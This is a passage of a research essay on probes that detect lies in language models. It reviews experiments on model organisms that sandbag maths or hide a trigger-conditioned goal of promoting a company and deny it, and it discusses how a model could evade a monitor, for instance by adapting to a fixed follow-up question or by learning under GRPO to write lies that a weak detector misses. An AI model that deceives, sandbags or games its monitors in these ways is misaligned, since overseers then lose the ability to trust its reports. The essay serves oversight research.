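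For the gender secrets, the axial probe seems to be at fault. After the same question, the self-report logit reached 0.96 and 0.97 and the oracle 0.98 and 0.99, so the activations contained information that separated the lies from the honest denials, but the axial probe did not use it well. A set of plain linear probes did better on the model that assumes a woman, at 0.90, and worse on the one that assumes a man, at 0.76. The translation test is independent evidence that these models hold the belief. Here the self-report logit, which needs the least compute, would have been the better choice.

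### The maths sandbagger

The model that fails maths questions on purpose, known as a sandbagger, was the only one that every method struggled with. The oracle did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, but caught only 6% of the lies at the 2% false-alarm rate, about the same as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when somebody asks about it with no lead-up. They also point to its wording, since the sandbagger reasons that it is "trained to" underperform, while the gender models reason that they know the user is male or female. The sandbagger's claim is about its own history and may be represented differently.

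To test the idea about belief, they added an earlier turn in which a user asked a maths question and the sandbagger gave one of its own deliberately wrong answers. The user then asked whether the model underperformed, and it denied doing so, as before. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. It also rose for the other models when an example of their hidden behaviour came first, though by less. It went from 0.81 to 0.93 for the model that assumes a woman and from 0.91 to 0.99 for the one that invents citations.

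Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the probe works and that the sandbagger lacks the belief until it sees an example of its own behaviour. This is plausible, because a model that sandbags only on maths may not need a standing belief about doing so. The 94% result from Cooney and colleagues does not contradict this, since every question in that test contained maths.

However, the added turn also changes the kind of lie. The transcript now contains a wrong answer to a maths question, followed by a claim that the model always does its best, whereas nothing in the original transcript contradicted the denial. The FIBS probes were trained mainly on statements that contradict their transcripts, so the added turn makes the sandbagger's denial much more like their training data. The model could recognise the contradiction by checking the sum, without drawing on any goal of its own.

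Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the original Qwen 3.6 27B the same transcripts, wrong answers included, and reading its activations after the same question. If a probe on the original model also reached about 0.93, the visible mistake would explain the rise. If the probe scored much lower, the sandbagger's own training would have to contribute to the rise.

Hollinsworth and colleagues are also inconsistent about when they doubt a model's belief. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the seven models from Cooney and colleagues hold their goals in every context, so their denials are always lies. They question this only for the sandbagger, the model on which the probe failed. The test is meant to find out whether the probe's low scores can be trusted, so a low score cannot count as evidence that the model lacks the belief. The oracle's difficulty with the same model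 is some evidence that the belief is missing, but the oracle read activations from the same text and may miss the same things as the probe. I think the sandbagger result should count neither for nor against the probe until somebody checks whether the model has the belief without reading activations after a question.

### The cloud-provider model

Hollinsworth and colleagues did have a separate check for the cloud-provider model. Its system prompts for enterprise and free users differ by one word, and only the enterprise version should make the model promote the fictional company Bird Labs.

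On new questions about graphics processors, the model recommended Bird Labs to 158 of 159 enterprise users and to none of 159 free users. A secret password made it reveal its goal in 99 of 100 enterprise conversations and 1 of 100 free ones. It denied the goal in every interrogation under both settings, but its recommendations and the password results both indicate that the goal is active for enterprise users and dormant for free users.

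The probe's scores follow this pattern. It flagged nearly all the denials to enterprise users and hardly any of those to free users. If a model lies only when it believes otherwise in the same conversation, the low scores for free users are probably correct. The case is stronger than the sandbagger's because the evidence about the model's behaviour came from outside the probe.

The separation is not perfect, because the free-tier denials still scored higher than honest denials of other goals in about three pairs out of four (an AUROC of 0.745). Some knowledge of the hidden goal may survive in the free setting, or questions about recommending companies may simply get higher scores. Running the same questions through the original Qwen model, which has no knowledge of Bird Labs, would help to tell which.

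Even if the probe is right about what the model believes, it would mislead an auditor who only spoke to the model as a free user. When asked, the model would deny having a hidden goal and pass the lie detector, even though the same weights steer paying customers towards Bird Labs. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that probing may detect no risk if a malicious persona is inactive at the time. An auditor could instead ask whether the model would treat an enterprise customer differently, but the researchers did not test whether the free-tier persona knows the answer.

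Smith and colleagues found a similar dependence on context without any fine-tuning. When a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the plain statement had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its false answer was better described as honest. Labelling that answer a lie would therefore make a good probe look wrong for not flagging it.

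### Liars' Bench and its successor

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies, both prompted and trained-in, that open models told for different reasons and about different things. According to Cooney and colleagues, the strategic-deception and unrelated-questions methods had a balanced accuracy near chance in many of the collection's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a follow-up probe on four of its datasets. They appended "Was your last response deceptive?" with "No" as the prefilled answer, and trained a linear probe on the last token using 1,000 examples from DolusChat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported near-perfect results for a similar method on their own tests.

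They also trained what they call an upper-bound probe on half of the dataset under test and scored it on the other half. It reads the same token after the same question as the ordinary probe. If the upper-bound probe also fails, the activations after the question may lack the information. If it succeeds, a linear direction can separate the lies, and the ordinary probe has learned the wrong one. The table gives AUROCs at about two-thirds of each model's depth.

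| Type of lie | Mistral Small 24B, follow-up probe | Mistral Small 24B, upper bound | Gemma 2 27B, follow-up probe | Gemma 2 27B, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, under instruction | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
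| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The follow-up probe was useless or worse on all four. Where it scored 0.12, it ranked the lies below the honest answers in 88% of pairs, so reversing its output would have made it a good detector. Other probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on the same examples and applied without a question also ranked lies below honest answers on this dataset. The researchers suggest that a direction learned from plain fabrications points the opposite way when a model denies dangerous knowledge under safety pressure. Someone monitoring a real model would not know in advance for which kinds of lie to reverse the output.

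In the upper-bound results, the AUROC of 1.00 on the gender secret may not mean that the lie is perfectly readable after the question, because the two halves of a dataset share quirks that the probe can use. For instance, if the lies answer different questions from the honest replies, the probe can learn to recognise the questions. The figures for Gemma 2 27B suggest that this happens. The survey by Cooney and colleagues lists no gender-secret model built on Gemma 2 27B, so this model appears to have been processing another model's denials. If so, its score of 0.77 cannot come from a secret it was trained to hide.

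Doubtful labels may also hold down some of the scores. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the multiple-choice dataset for Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. For the gender secret, a *Liars' Bench* model trained to believe that the user is male assumed so only 49% of the time on new tasks, compared with 78% for the newer Qwen 3.6 models. Some of the *Liars' Bench* model's denials may therefore not have been lies, and a probe may have been right not to flag them.

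The follow-up probe was also near chance when the system prompt told the model to make false claims about itself, so weak beliefs cannot explain all of its failures. A more likely cause is the probe's narrow training data. The FIBS probes were trained on about 150 times as many examples, spread over 28 families, and reached 0.81 and 0.83 on gender secrets without training on any. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a follow-up question does little to help a probe detect unfamiliar lies unless the probe was trained on a wide range of others.

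## Whether a deceptive model could learn to defeat a fixed question

The model organisms in these tests learned to hide a habit from anyone who asked about it, but they were not trained to hide it from a probe. In half of their lie-inducing prompts, Cooney and colleagues told the model to maintain its lie, which affects how it answers a follow-up question. They did not train the model to evade the detectors, which they list as a limitation, so their results provide little evidence about a model that has learned to make its internals look innocent to a detector.

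### How a reading could fail

Suppose a model has told a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a researcher appends "Did you respond truthfully?". The model could keep lying and answer "Yes". This would fool anyone who trusts the answer and weaken the self-report logit, but it might not fool a probe, because the "Yes" is a second falsehood, which is what the FIBS probes learned to detect.

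A more serious problem would arise if the model's activations after the question came to resemble those that follow an honest reply, even though the model still represented "Sydney" as false when it wrote the word. In the earlier example, the contrast score for the Sydney conversation would fall from 0.50 towards the −0.40 of the Canberra conversation. A probe at the end marker of the original reply might still detect the lie, because the question cannot affect the activations before it.

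The model might also stop representing what it did as a lie. For example, an agent that sends money to a stranger might come to treat the payment as part of its job. If asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", it would then answer "No" sincerely but falsely. Even a perfect lie detector would give that answer a low score, and reading the activations before the question would not help. But the agent needs an account number and an amount to make the payment, so a factual question, such as who received the money, might still get an accurate answer.

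### The reporter problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training may not produce a reading that reports what a model knows. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor within the system takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, even though nobody can see it on screen.

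The natural remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People know the right answers only for scenes they understand, so the developers train the reporter on those scenes and hope that it also answers honestly about the rest.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training does not distinguish. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Suppose people judge all 1,000 scenes in the training set correctly. Both reporters then give the right answer every time and have the same loss. They disagree only when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, and the training set has no such scene. If people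 misjudge ten of the scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for solving the problem. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers depend on the internal state without reporting what the state represents.

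These arguments show only that training could produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

A probe that reads activations after a follow-up question is a kind of reporter, and its training data has the same gap. A probe could learn most FIBS labels by detecting what a competent reader would conclude from the transcript. To rule this out, researchers need cases that no reader could judge from the text. The best example so far is the pair of models that gave the same denial when only one was lying. The FIBS probe distinguished them, so it must have used something beyond the transcript, at least for that goal.

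### Why a fixed question might be easy to game

Even a probe that has learned to read the right thing could stop working if the model changes. A fixed question seems especially vulnerable because the same words end every transcript, and a model could learn to recognise them, just as a sleeper agent recognises its trigger. Also, the researcher adds the question to a copy of the conversation, so nothing the model computes in that copy affects its work for the user.

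A change to the model's weights that takes effect only when the question is present would alter the activations at the question but leave the earlier ones unchanged, so the model could perform its main task exactly as before. To look honest at the end marker, it would have to change the earlier activations, which it also uses to choose its next words and actions. That change is more likely to make it worse at its task.

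Even if a model could easily learn to defeat a fixed question, something would still have to cause it to do so. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its score on an objective. If that objective does not depend on the reading of the model's internals, training does not directly reward the model for making that reading look honest.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) provide some evidence that an internal signal can survive when a model learns to bluff under a reward that doesn't depend on a probe. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from some facts and rules. The model got a fixed reward for claiming that it followed, even without a proof. When the conclusion did not follow, this bluff still earned the reward, while the honest answer earned one only if the model also listed everything that did follow. When the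 reward for the honest answer was too small, the model learned to bluff almost every time. A linear probe fitted before this training still separated puzzles whose conclusion followed from those whose conclusion did not afterwards, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

However, with its old threshold, the probe misclassified between 55% and 98% of the puzzles on which the model could bluff. So training can spoil a detector as a side effect, even when it leaves the underlying signal intact. This probe used no follow-up question, and the puzzles are far simpler than an agent's work.

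Another reply is that the model uses the same weights for a monitor's question as for any other. Users often ask a model whether it is sure or whether it did what they wanted, and a model that processed all such questions badly would be a worse assistant. A change that defeated the monitor without this harm would have to be very narrow, applying only to the monitor's exact words. Models can learn narrow rules, but the cloud-provider model learned its one-word trigger because researchers trained it to.

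The replies about training and shared weights are also in tension. The more a monitor's question resembles what users ask, the more ordinary training will affect how the model processes it. If human raters prefer a reassuring "Yes, I checked everything" to an admission, training will reward the model for denying its mistakes. Keeping a probe out of training therefore does not remove every reason for its reading to drift, although this pressure acts on the answer and might not change the activations in earlier layers.

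A model also cannot foresee every wording a monitor might use. A defence that worked only for "Did you lie?" would fail against "Was that accurate?". Varying the question therefore helps, but it offers limited protection because models tend to process sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. That similarity helps a probe trained on one wording work on another, and it could also help an evasive habit spread across wordings.

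A capable model might defeat the question without training on the reading. Cooney and colleagues point out that it could recognise when lie detectors are being tested and make its lies easier to detect then, saving subtler ones for real use. They know of no study of this in lie detection. The strategy would require the model to control its own activations, which is harder than choosing what to say. The evidence that models can report on their internal states is weak, and controlling those states deliberately would be a further step.

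### What happens when lie detectors are used in training

The argument that training does not reward a model for evading the reading fails if developers use the reading in training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences which replies a model learns to prefer. They assumed that cheap labellers prefer a convincing lie to the truth, while expensive labellers recognise lies and reject them. The detector's output determines which replies the expensive labellers see.

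They used the paired replies in DolusChat. In one example, an executive asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app either admits or conceals that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the data, with correct labels, and used it to label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring the truthful reply was

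P(truth preferred) = exp(R_truth) / [exp(R_truth) + exp(R_lie)]

where R is the value of each reply. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected one about 12% of the time.

The researchers then trained models on these preferences in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The scores come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict the labellers' preferences. In DPO, the model learns directly from the fixed pairs, without writing its own replies. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on the same 100 prompts.

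| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The GRPO model in the second row could gain from lying only by favouring the kinds of lie that the detector misses. The detector caught 57% of lies, so the average reward for a lie in the data was 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29, much less than the 1 for telling the truth. The model had many chances to find lies that the detector misses during GRPO. The lack of such chances in DPO probably explains why DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their replies at realistic detection rates.

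With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of the model's replies once the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. Changing the detector's threshold was enough to cross this boundary. The detector caught about 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 68% at 0.1%. A developer who lowered the false positive rate to save money could therefore end up with a far more deceptive model.

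The outcome also depended on how far training let the model move from its starting point. GRPO maximised

reward − β × KL

where KL measures how much the model's replies differ from those of a reference model and β sets the penalty for differing. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β rose. When β was below 0.05, around 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

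In *Scaling Trends*, Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiments with a similar algorithm on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of replies that were undetected lies fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

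The larger models were more honest before this training, so this result does not show that detectors become harder to evade as models grow. The smallest models initially gave deceptive replies about 80% of the time, and the largest less than 20%. With weaker detectors, larger reward models were also better at favouring undetected lies over honest replies. In one experiment, even a 70-billion-parameter model gave deceptive replies to 78% of test prompts after training with a detector that caught 60% of lies.

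Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried appending the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prefilled "Yes" before applying the probe. When the probe was trained on the same dataset the replies came from, this made almost no difference to its AUROC or to how deceptive the trained models became. When the probe was trained on other datasets, the question improved it on Llama, a lot in one case and a little in the other, but made it worse on Qwen. So the question did not make training with a detector noticeably safer or more dangerous.

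Neither study tests the main worry about a fixed question, because the detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training. The model in training never processed the follow-up question and had no reason to change its activations. It could evade the detector only by writing different text. Hollinsworth and colleagues later refitted the probe on the activations of trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models and found the same rates of undetected deception. This suggests that the models had learned to write lies that are hard to detect, without learning to hide them internally.

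Other researchers have trained models to evade monitors that read their activations. *Scaling Trends* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues included a deception probe in the reward and found that a strong enough penalty, either for moving away from the original model or for triggering the probe, prevents evasion. Training against a probe can therefore teach a model to evade it, but doesn't always. It remains to be tested how easily a model could learn to do this at an appended question, where changing the activations has so few drawbacks.

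### Keeping the reading out of training

The simplest safeguard is to use the reading only to check a finished model, rather than to train it. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people looking for a French speaker. One asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first to succeed does speak French. The other puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person to say a given sentence in French, so a passer-by who knows no French looks up the translation and collects the money. The test is equally hard in both cases, but only the poster gives people a reason to prepare for it.

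The essay also considers the objection that good models may be rare and detectors weak. Suppose 1% of candidate models are honest, and an honest model is twice as likely to pass the test as a dishonest one. The chance that a model which passes is honest is then

(0.01 × 2) / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Even if honest models were 50 times as likely to pass, the chance would be only about a third. Keeping a probe out of training preserves whatever accuracy it has, but cannot make a weak probe strong.

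Repeated checking also weakens the separation. Suppose a dishonest model has a 10% chance of passing. A developer who independently trains ten such models and keeps any that pass has a 65% chance of keeping at least one dishonest model. This selection pressure is much weaker than training on the probe's score for thousands of replies, but it grows with every attempt. Developers could limit it by recording how often they use each test and reserving some tests for the final decision.

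The line between training and checking is not always clear either. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with good behaviour. Some of these are more useful in training and others when held back for checking, and what developers hold back determines what they can still measure. A developer who trains a model to answer "Did you lie?" honestly should therefore not rely on that question alone to check the result. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling, to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used for labelling.

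### Varying the question and the place to read

Researchers can train a probe on many wordings of the question and keep others back for testing. If the probe's output indicates honesty after the familiar wordings but not after the new ones, the model may have adapted to the familiar ones. Some wordings also work better than others even on a model that hasn't adapted, so researchers need to compare the results with those from an earlier version of the model.

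Using several questions at once can produce more false alarms. If each of five questions has a false positive rate of 1%, and the errors are independent, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever any score is high has a false positive rate of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. To lower that rate, the researchers would have to raise the thresholds, and the monitor would miss more lies. Picking one question at random for each reading avoids this problem and still prevents the model from relying on a single phrase. Some of the questions should be factual, because factual questions might still work on an agent that no longer represents its payment to a stranger as misconduct.

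Reading the activations both with and without the suffix gives stronger protection. A change that affects only the processing at the question would not change the activations at the end marker, so a probe there could still give a high score. A growing gap between the two readings would be a warning sign, but a gap can also have innocent causes, such as a chat format that deletes the model's reasoning when the question is added. Researchers should therefore measure the gap before training, keep the chat format the same, and look for changes.

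### Refitting after an update

An update can change a model's activations even if the model isn't trying to evade the probe, so developers need to check the probe after every update. Resetting the threshold takes the least work, and the results of Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that it is often the most urgent step. Developers only need to collect ordinary honest answers from the new model and score them after the same question.

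Refitting the probe itself requires new, reliably labeled examples of lies, and it may help less than hoped, as happened with the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues. Refitting can also hide a problem. If the old probe fails on the updated model and a new one succeeds, the developer has a working detector but should still find out what changed, so it is worth keeping the old probe to compare with the new one.

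Neither step helps if the model no longer represents its act as a lie. A new probe trained on lies about capital cities might detect those lies perfectly and still give a low score to an agent that considers its theft legitimate. Detecting such an agent requires evidence from its behaviour.

The most direct way to test all these safeguards would be to train model organisms against the detectors, as Cooney and colleagues propose. Researchers could train a model to defeat a detector that uses a single question, then measure how much signal remains with other wordings and at the end marker. If the signal disappeared only at the trained question, varying the question would be a good defence. If it disappeared everywhere, the appended question would not be the main weakness. Cooney and colleagues warn that such tests may underestimate the danger, because researchers have far less computing power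 and data than the companies that train the most capable models.
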